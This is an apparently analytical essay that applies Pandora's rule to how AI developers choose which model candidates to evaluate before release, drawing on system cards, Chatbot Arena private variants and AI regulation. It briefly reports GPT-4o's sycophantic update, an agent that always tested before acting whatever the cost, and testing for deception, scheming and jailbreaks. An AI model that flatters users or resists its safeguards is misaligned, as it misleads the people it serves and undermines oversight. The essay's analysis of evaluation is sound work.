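A developer's staff may not follow the best plan even when they know the odds. In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris asked 60 people in Cyprus to play 100 rounds each of a game with two boxes. The risky box had a 25% chance of holding 100 coins and was otherwise empty. The safe box had a 50% chance of holding between 41 and 99 coins and was otherwise empty. The amount in the safe box changed every round, and the players knew what it was. Opening each box cost 20 coins.

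Half the players could keep only a box they had opened. Their best plan was to start with the risky box if the safe one could hold fewer than 60 coins, and with the safe box if it could hold more. The others had to open at least one box but could then take the second unopened. Their best plan was always to start with the risky box and, if it was empty, take the safe one unopened.

| | Only opened boxes allowed | Second box may stay unopened |
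|---|---|---|
| Rounds that should start with the risky box | about 32% | 100% |
| Rounds that did | 31% | 76% |
| Rounds with the best first move | 74% | 76% |
| Rounds with every move best | 58% | 75% |
| Average coins per round, including 40 given at the start | 55.2 | 69.9 |

People changed their order in the direction the theory predicts. The close match between 32% and 31% is partly luck, though, since about a quarter of first moves in that group were wrong and the errors in each direction roughly cancelled out. Players who could leave the second box unopened improved with practice, and made every move correctly in 82% of the last 50 rounds. The other group didn't improve. This difference in learning disappeared in further sessions with a fixed amount in the safe box, which suggests that the best order is harder to learn when it keeps changing.

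Most of the extra coins came from being allowed to skip an inspection. Perfect play would have earned an average of about 58 coins in the first group and 71 in the second, so both groups came within about three coins of perfect play.

However, evaluation was not fully optional for the second group, because they had to open one box. Without that requirement, the best plan in every round would have been to open neither. For instance, if the safe box could hold 80 coins, taking it unopened was worth 40 on average, while opening the risky box first was worth 35. The experiment is closer to a company that insists on evaluating a model before each release, but not necessarily the one it releases.

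In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a similar problem to Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One of three boxes held a prize worth 1. The model could check boxes before choosing one, but each check multiplied the final reward by a discount factor. It could also choose a box it hadn't checked. Over 100 puzzles, the model matched the benchmark policy 94% of the time when the prompt gave the odds and it could reason before answering. It matched 23% of the time without the odds, and 20% of the time with the odds but no reasoning.

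In the main text, the benchmark chooses a box once its probability exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise checks the likeliest box. This rule is not always optimal. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.5, the benchmark checks first and earns 0.35 on average, while choosing at once earns 0.4. The rewards are therefore a safer guide than the match rates. The model's average reward was 0.625 with the odds and 0.476 without them, compared with 0.649 for the benchmark.

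In a more realistic task, an agent had to write code to read a file whose format it didn't know. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested its assumptions before running any code, even when running the code cost less. When Ding and colleagues supplied estimated odds for each format during training, the agent adapted to the costs, although its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. A developer that delegates its evaluations to an agent may need to state the odds and costs explicitly, because the agent may otherwise follow a fixed routine.

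### From routing to releases

The router's calculations would work for a release with little change and would add almost nothing to the cost of the evaluations. Fitting the distributions would be much harder. The retrieval router had 400 calibration questions, enough to estimate a normal distribution's standard deviation with a typical error of about 4%. With ten comparable past releases, the typical error would be about 24%. That error would carry over directly to the distance between a candidate's mean and its reservation value.

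A developer would also struggle to tell whether the method was helping. Even with 7,008 questions in the maths test, most differences between the best rules at a given price were too small to be statistically significant. A router can benefit from a small average gain because it repeats the choice thousands of times, but over a dozen releases, random variation would hide a gain of that size.

Mistakes also do far more harm in a release. The router's worst outcome is a wrong answer to one question, plus whatever it spent getting that answer. A released model can repeat the same fault for every user, and a normal distribution fitted to ordinary results may assign almost no probability to a severe fault.

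Suppose a developer expects a candidate to be better than its current model by 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and an evaluation costs 0.2. If the difference is normally distributed, the evaluation prevents an expected loss of only 0.08, so the developer should release the candidate without evaluating it. Adding a 1% chance that the candidate is worse than the current model by 50 raises the expected loss to about 0.58, well above the cost of the evaluation, so the developer should evaluate the candidate first.

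## What developers' release documents show

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card or model card that reports how it tested the model and what it found. These cards are the closest thing to a public record of which candidates a developer evaluated and how closely the tested version matched the released one.

### Whether developers tested the version they released

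All the results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a "near-final release checkpoint", so xAI had published no results for the checkpoint it released. The final changes may have been trivial, but xAI doesn't describe them.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from the deployed checkpoint unless xAI notes otherwise. But the outside testers, who tried to get past the model's refusals and looked for deception and scheming, had only an early snapshot.

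Grok 4.20 runs in two modes, as a single agent or as a group of subagents, and xAI did most of its testing on the single agent. It reports no multi-agent results for its tests of dangerous capabilities, carrying out harmful tasks, resisting malicious instructions hidden in other material, or lying under pressure. It also reports none for its automated alignment audit, which puts the model under pressure to misbehave. xAI gives a specific reason for leaving out multi-agent results only for the lying test, which overrides instructions the subagents need. Where xAI tested both modes, the results sometimes differed. For example, the error in the model's stated confidence was 0.19 for the single agent and 0.26 for the group.

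A candidate includes the software and instructions around a checkpoint, because these also affect its behaviour. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut Grok 4 Fast's rate of dishonest answers from 0.47 to 0.21. xAI writes in one passage that it adopted such an instruction, but in another that the deployed version has none.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, covers the final snapshot unless it specifies another. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran automated tests on several snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and published the highest score on each test, which may come from a version that customers cannot use. This is a sensible, cautious way to estimate the most a model could do, because the highest of several noisy scores overstates a dangerous ability.

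OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of size and cost. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of Sol and a "railfree" version.

For Google DeepMind, the evidence is indirect and comes from a public leaderboard, where researchers identified ten of Google's unreleased models in early 2025.

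Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can currently confirm that the tested and released versions of a model match, so readers have to take the developer's word for it. Comparing companies is also difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often run different tests, and that even the same benchmark may come in different versions or with different tools.

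### Letting one model's results stand in for another's

Developers reduce evaluation work the most by relying on results for a similar model. Because Sonnet 5 was less capable than Anthropic's best models, Anthropic assessed its chemical and biological risks with automated tests alone. It skipped expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A month later, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it considered at least as capable overall.

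xAI did something similar when it kept Grok 4's assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks for Grok 4 Fast. The hacking results support that choice. Grok 4 Fast solved 30% of the challenges in CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, while xAI later gave Grok 4's score as 43%.

OpenAI used proxy tests, such as short hacking puzzles, to decide which models needed its most open-ended hacking test. That test gives a model several days to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Sol found credible leads but could not turn them into a working attack of the most serious kind, so OpenAI ruled out its highest risk level, "Critical", for Sol. It extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna because both did worse than Sol on the proxy tests.

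Starting with the strongest model makes sense here because a reassuring result also applies to the weaker models in the family. If Sol had reached the Critical level, OpenAI would have had to test the other two or assume that they had reached it too. Pandora's rule assumes that candidates are independent, but these models are correlated, and OpenAI made use of that correlation.

This reasoning works for abilities that grow with a model's size, but a weaker model isn't necessarily a better-behaved one. OpenAI ran the following two tests on all three models, and higher scores are better:

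| | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to difficult prompts about gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Avoiding overwriting a user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

OpenAI also forecasts how often a new model will break its content rules by having the model write new replies to past user conversations. For GPT-5.6, it published this forecast only for Sol, although the gore scores suggest that Terra and Luna needed it more.

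Assessments that depend on one another can also become outdated together. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Opus 5's assessment had referred to the earlier "very low" rating for Fable 5, so the incidents are relevant to Opus 5 too.

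### What evaluations cost developers

Few developers publish how much money or computing their evaluations take, but some published figures are large. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many topics. That is equivalent to running 1,000 A100s for 29 days, and would cost about $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 per GPU hour.

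Even one benchmark can be expensive on the wrong model. Parv Mahajan, co-author of the blog post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), reports accidentally spending $6,000 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. The mistake was to run it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art.)

Only some of these expenses belong in the *cᵢ* of Pandora's problem, because developers pay the rest once, when they build a test. To learn how well human experts do, OpenAI had 19 PhD scientists attempt one set of laboratory questions and 12 attempt another. A test that Anthropic ran on Sonnet 5 compares models with 57 people who work on machine learning for biology. A developer can reuse such scores for every later candidate at no extra cost, so the expense of collecting them shouldn't affect the order in which it evaluates candidates.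 The expense of an uplift trial does belong in *cᵢ*, because the trial needs new sessions with people for each model.

Evaluation can also cause delay, though this is hard to separate from the burden of safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI paused a large training run until new safety and security requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. Such rules make evaluation mandatory before internal use as well as before public release.

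None of these documents gives the cost of running the full set of evaluations on one candidate. Without that figure, an outsider can't calculate a reservation value for any of the models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update describes a decision that went wrong in unusual detail. The update combined several changes that used more user feedback, users' saved memories and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

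One change rewarded the model for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Good results for each individual change were therefore weak evidence about the candidate model, which combined them.

OpenAI did evaluate the mixture, in several ways:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
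- In a trial with a small number of users, those who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, even though its published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and a test that cannot stop a launch has no value for the release decision.

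OpenAI describes its final decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it because testers were uneasy. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The theory behind Pandora's rule suggests a third option of finding out whether the testers were right.

As an invented example, suppose that a sound update would be worth 1 more than the existing model, a sycophantic one would be worth 10 less, and running a reliable test for sycophancy would subtract 0.2 from the result. If the only choices were launching and withholding, OpenAI should have launched whenever it thought the chance of sycophancy was below about 9%. With the test available, launching at once would be best only below 2%, and testing would be best between 2% and 80%. A vague warning can therefore justify more testing even when it is too weak to justify cancelling a launch.

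OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The previous version was a good fallback and OpenAI could return to it quickly, but in the meantime ChatGPT had an audience of 500 million people a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

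Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to give more weight to expert testers.

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. But it published a separate evaluation report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October 2026 update to two existing models. That report has sections on mental health, hallucination and deceptive interactions with users.

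### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of pairwise comparisons.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used Chatbot Arena to test models before release. They analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models, and collected a sample of live comparisons between January and March 2025 to identify anonymous models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google, nearly all versions of Gemini. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private variants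 from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older. A Gemini model reached the top of the leaderboard on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model displaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained first place a day later. A company is unlikely to develop a new model that quickly, so they think Google was testing several at once. This is plausible, but the dates alone don't prove it.

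A company that tests several variants and publishes only the best score may find a variant that really is better, but it may also benefit from a lucky score. Singh and colleagues simulated this with variants whose scores averaged 1,200. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. If the scores were normally distributed, these results would imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

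They also tested the effect on the real site, using models from Cohere, the company where many of them worked:

| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,052 | 1,069 | 4 |
| Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,059 | 1,097 | 9 |

Arena objected that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and the published figures support the objection. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. A gap of 17 points or more between identical models would then arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

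But a company exploits random error when it keeps only its best score. With that standard error, the higher of two identical models' scores would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high. The gap between the two different variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

Arena estimates a smaller gain from luck, about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also argues that helping companies find their best model is good, which is right for choosing among similar variants. But the chosen variant's inflated score misleads people who compare it with the score of a rival that submitted only one model.

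Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so their study can't show how Meta used its results. Testing 27 variants in such a short time also doesn't reveal an order of evaluation, because a company can test many candidates in parallel without choosing which goes first.

Developers also had little reason to limit the tests. Arena's users did the work without pay, and when a test costs the developer almost nothing, every candidate that might beat the fallback is worth testing. The cost may even be negative, because companies also receive conversations they can use for training. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three.

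They recommended that Arena publish every score permanently and set a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. A model tested this way now has a preliminary score until it has collected enough new votes after its release.

Singh and colleagues had warned that the version on the leaderboard might differ from the one available to customers. Under the policy, a company that gives Arena's users early access to a model and wants a score for it must now confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released version.

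### Untested, partly tested and unreported

Critics sometimes describe a model as "released without safety evals" when all they know is that the developer published no results. There are three separate possibilities:

- **The developer ran no evaluation.** None of these documents establishes such a case. That is weak evidence that it never happens, since a developer that skipped every test would have little reason to publish a report on it.
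- **The developer left out one kind of evaluation.** OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. Anthropic chose not to run uplift trials on Sonnet 5.
- **The developer evaluated a model and did not report the results.** This describes the private variants on Arena, whose scores only Arena and the companies saw.

GPT-5.4 Pro could belong to any of the three. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, but published safety results only for Thinking. Despite its title, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* acknowledges that OpenAI may have tested Pro without publishing the results.

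After readers responded, Mahajan and his co-author added that Pro is probably the Thinking model with more computing power for each answer, rather than a separate model. One reader had quoted OpenAI as saying that an earlier Pro version, o3-pro, used the same underlying model as o3. In reply, the two cited the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI called the Thinking version's results "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat most of the tests on Pro.

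OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran those tests again, because the Thinking version was already close to the threshold for "High" biological risk and the extra computing power could have pushed Pro over it. This is the clearest example in these documents of a developer choosing an evaluation because its result could change a decision.

Published results can also be wrong. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. Anthropic (2026) corrected its description of how it had graded one benchmark for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Neither company has indicated that the errors affected its decision to release.

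### Why release records do not reveal the order

None of these documents shows a developer calculating a reservation value or ranking candidates by a score that combines uncertainty with the cost of evaluation. Developers may do something similar in private, but they more likely rely on judgement and a fixed sequence of tests. OpenAI, for example, described running its safety checks on a promising candidate before trying it with users.

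To check whether a developer followed Pandora's rule, an outsider would need to know every candidate, what the developer expected of each, what each evaluation cost, the order of evaluation and the fallback at each step. Most of this is missing from the cards, which mainly describe the candidate the developer chose. Anthropic mentions "production release candidates" in the plural but doesn't list them.

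Even a long record of releases would reveal little about the order. In the example with candidates A, B and C under mandatory evaluation, the two orders discussed earlier lead to almost the same releases:

| Order of evaluation | Releases A | Releases B | Releases C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B (Pandora's rule) | 55.8% | 35.6% | 8.5% |
| A, B, C (expected value per cost) | 57.1% | 35.6% | 7.3% |

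An observer who saw only the released models would need several thousand releases to tell these two developers apart with any confidence. With a log of when each evaluation began, the observer would need only one release, because one developer evaluates C first and the other evaluates A first.

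## Who bears the loss from a bad release, and what required evaluation changes

The public has more reason to care whether a developer evaluated the candidate it released than in what order it evaluated its candidates. Whether skipping that evaluation is sensible depends on how bad the candidate could be and who would bear the loss. A and B can illustrate both points. Their numbers are invented, so they show how the incentives work but not how large the effects are for real models.

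### When the developer bears the loss

Suppose A's worst value is −8 instead of 1, so A has a 25% chance of being worth −8, a 50% chance of 2 and a 25% chance of 5. B is still equally likely to be worth 0 or 3, each evaluation still costs 0.25, and the fallback is still worth 0.

| | A with a worst value of 1 | A with a worst value of −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Reservation value | 4 | 4 |
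| Backup value | 2 | −7 |
| Best first step when evaluation is optional | evaluate B | evaluate A |

The reservation value stays at 4 because it depends only on the outcome of 5. The backup value is the fallback value below which releasing A unexamined is justified. It now solves 0.25 × (*b* + 8) = 0.25, so it falls to −7.

If the developer evaluates A first, there are three possible results:

- If A is worth 5, the developer releases it.
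- If A is worth 2, the developer evaluates B and releases the better of the two, for 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25 on average.
- If A is worth −8, the developer releases B without evaluating it, for 1.5 on average.

The expected payoff is −0.25 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 2.5.

If the developer evaluates B first, it then evaluates A regardless of B's value. When B is worth 3, evaluating A yields an expected 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 = 3.25. When B is worth 0, evaluating A yields an expected 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 = 2, because the developer keeps the fallback if A is worth −8. The expected payoff of starting with B is −0.25 + 0.5 × 3.25 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.375.

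The developer should therefore evaluate A first, in line with Pandora's rule. Starting with B was better in the original example only because the developer could release A without evaluating it if B failed. Releasing A that way would now earn 0.25 on average, compared with 2 for evaluating it.

### When the loss falls on other people

Now suppose A's worst outcome is still worth −8 to everyone together, but other people bear a loss of 9 and the outcome is still worth 1 to the developer. To the developer, A is the same as the original A, with a backup value of 2. The developer therefore evaluates B first and, if B is worth 0, releases A without evaluating it.

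B fails half the time, and A is harmful in a quarter of those cases, so the chance of a harmful release is one in eight. The expected loss to others is 9/8 = 1.125. The developer's expected payoff is 2.625, so the total expected payoff to the developer and others is 2.625 − 1.125 = 1.5.

Evaluating A after B fails would cost 0.25 and reduce everyone's combined loss by 2 on average. The evaluation is worth nothing to the developer, because the developer prefers even A's worst outcome to the fallback.

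*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that deploy AI systems vulnerable to attack. It measures social welfare as the company's profit minus *e* × *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a breach, *L* is the loss and *e* is the weight given to harm to outsiders. A company that ignores this term deploys at least as much AI as is best for society, and sometimes more. A regulator that can limit deployment but cannot control the company's spending on defence has to rely more on cutting deployment.

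In the example, the developer and the public agree about A's reservation value and disagree only about its backup value. They could also disagree about the order of evaluation if a model's most profitable abilities were dangerous. If A's best outcome were worth 5 to the developer but harmed other people by 3, A's reservation value to everyone combined would be about 1.67, below B's 2.5.

### Why requiring evaluation is not enough

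Suppose a regulator requires the developer to evaluate any model before releasing it. The developer now follows Pandora's rule and evaluates A first. If A turns out to be harmful, it evaluates B, and if B is worth 0, it releases A anyway, because it counts A as worth 1. The payoff to everyone together is

−0.25 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.25 + 0.25 × (−0.25 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−8)) = 1.4375.

The chance of a harmful release is still one in eight. The rule only raises the average cost of evaluation, from 0.375 to 0.4375.

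If the regulator also bars release after a bad result, the −8 in the last term becomes 0, and the payoff rises to 2.4375. The bar alone would achieve nothing, because a developer that doesn't evaluate A after B fails never gets a bad result that would block the release.

| Rule | Payoff to the developer | Average loss to others | Payoff to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.625 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
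| Bar on release after a bad result | 2.625 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Required evaluation | 2.5625 | 1.125 | 1.4375 |
| Required evaluation and a bar | 2.4375 | 0 | 2.4375 |

The combined rule still falls 0.0625 short of the 2.5 that a developer would earn if it bore the whole loss. When A fails, the rule forces the developer to evaluate B, although B can't be worse than the fallback.

Making the developer pay for the harm could avoid this waste, and in the example it would only have to pay for part of it. If it expected to pay more than 1 of the 9, it would evaluate A first and never release A after a bad result, and the payoff to everyone would be 2.5.

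However, liability works only if the developer takes the risk seriously. Suppose the developer would have to pay the full 9 but believes that A has a 1% chance of being harmful instead of 25%, and a correspondingly higher chance of being worth 2. It would then expect 2.70 from evaluating B first and 2.68 from evaluating A first, so it would evaluate B first and, if B failed, release A without evaluating it.

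In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this problem with developers who expect less harm than the regulator does. They show that taxes on actual harm lead to the best outcome if both sides hold the same beliefs, but fail if developers are too optimistic or can't pay for a very large loss. Taxes on expected harm could work if the regulator knew what each developer believed. If it had to ask, developers would exaggerate their pessimism to pay less.

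In the proposed solution, the regulator allows immediate release if the risk is low enough. Otherwise, it limits the developer to a trial with a small number of users, then uses the result to decide whether to allow a wider release. Unlike an evaluation in Pandora's problem, the trial can itself harm people, and a larger trial can harm more of them.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy is the best in their model, but they judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs and leave out the fixed costs of testing. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they concluded that neither required testing nor regulatory approval was enough on its own, and favoured combining required tests with liability when testing is cheap.

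### What current rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, creates a voluntary framework for the United States.

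| | EU code | SB 53 | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require evaluation before release? | Yes, for companies that sign | Indirectly, through each large company's own safety framework | No |
| Does it require disclosure? | Yes, mainly to the regulator | Yes, to the public | No |
| Does it bar release after a bad result? | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | Not directly | No |
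| Does a new checkpoint trigger it? | If it materially changes the model or its risks | If it is a new or "substantially modified" model | No separate rule for updates |

**The EU code** comes closest to both requiring evaluation and setting a bar for models to meet. Signing it is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is meant to help companies comply with the Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most capable models and names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

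Signatories must complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before they put a model on the market. They can proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess it again. During development they need only run lighter tests at points they choose in advance. A developer with several checkpoints can therefore use these lighter tests to choose one, and run the full assessment only on the model it intends to release.

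A later checkpoint needs a new full assessment before release if it results from a deliberate change that seriously undermines the company's earlier case for safety. The code lists further training, new tools and more computing power per answer as examples of changes that might do so. The company can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still applies.

The code also reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

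- The company doesn't foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference between the models, and nothing else, gives reason to expect a material increase in the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need the outside evaluators that the code otherwise requires. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it may be able to rely on that result for all three.

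This exemption makes familiar candidates cheaper to evaluate than experimental ones, which raises their reservation values. The third condition matters a lot because a less capable model can still behave worse. If the earlier model stops counting as safe, the company has six months to find another suitable comparison or complete the assessment it skipped.

The bar's main weakness is that the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them, include a safety margin and consider harm to the public, but an overly optimistic company may still approve a model that a regulator would not. A release does not need approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office receives the company's report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

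However, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August. Signatories must keep track of their key risk decisions and provide that information on request, which could give the office some of the evaluation evidence missing from system cards.

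The EU's evaluation unit has limited capacity. It had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had called for a safety unit of 100 in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

**SB 53** relies mainly on disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company's safety framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Large developers must publish this framework and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A promise in the framework to evaluate every model, or to withhold one that fails, therefore becomes a legal duty, though a vaguer framework would create a weaker duty.

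Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, though they may remove trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A small update probably wouldn't require a new report. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out the yearly outside audits that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required.

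Disclosure can still change the decision of a developer that fears losing customers or being sued. In the example with A and B, the developer would choose the best plan if it expected a harmful release to cost it more than 1. But a report that covers only the released model can't reveal a harm that the developer never tested for.

**The US order** directs federal agencies to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to decide which models are advanced enough to be "covered". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency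 that approves medicines.

The government may find a danger that the developer missed, but under the order alone the developer can decline to take part or release the model despite a bad result. Whether the order covers a new checkpoint depends on how advanced the model is, and the order does not specify when an update needs another evaluation.

### The case against requiring evaluation for every release

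If A's worst outcome is worth 1 to everyone, there is no harm to prevent, and requiring evaluation lowers the expected payoff by 0.0625 without changing which model the developer releases.

Whether the combined rule is worthwhile depends on how likely harm is and how well the evaluation detects it. Suppose that only some of A's poor outcomes cause the loss of 9 to others, and that the evaluation catches only some of those. Let *h* be the overall probability that A is harmful and *d* the share of harmful cases that the evaluation catches. Compared with having no rule, requiring evaluation and barring release after a detected harm changes the payoff to everyone by

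4*hd* − 0.0625.

The rule is therefore worthwhile only if *hd* is above about 1.6%. The chance that A is harmful must be above about 1.6% if the evaluation catches every harmful case, or about 16% if it catches one in ten. A regulator that requires an uninformative test for every small update could easily do more harm than good.

The threshold falls quickly as the possible loss grows. If the loss to others were 900 instead of 9, *hd* would only need to be about 0.014%. This supports strict rules for models that could cause a catastrophe, even if the chance is small and the tests are imperfect, and lighter rules for other models.

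False alarms also lower the payoff. If the evaluation always catches a harmful A but wrongly fails a sound one 10% of the time, the payoff under the combined rule falls from 2.44 to about 2.29. That is still well above the 1.5 without a rule, but the margin would be much smaller if harm were rare.

Delay may concern developers more than the price of the tests. The EU code treats at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as an appropriate time for most evaluations of systemic risk. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft of the US order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access and that some industry officials wanted 14. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that even the final limit of 30 days could make businesses wait for new abilities.

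Waiting can also be unsafe when a new checkpoint fixes a serious fault, because people remain exposed to the old model during the evaluation. In the meantime, the developer could withdraw the old model or return to an earlier version, if it has an acceptable one. A rule that delays every change equally would hold up an urgent repair for as long as an experimental upgrade.

A broad rule could also cover far more companies than intended. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to consider what models can do as well as how much computing went into training them.
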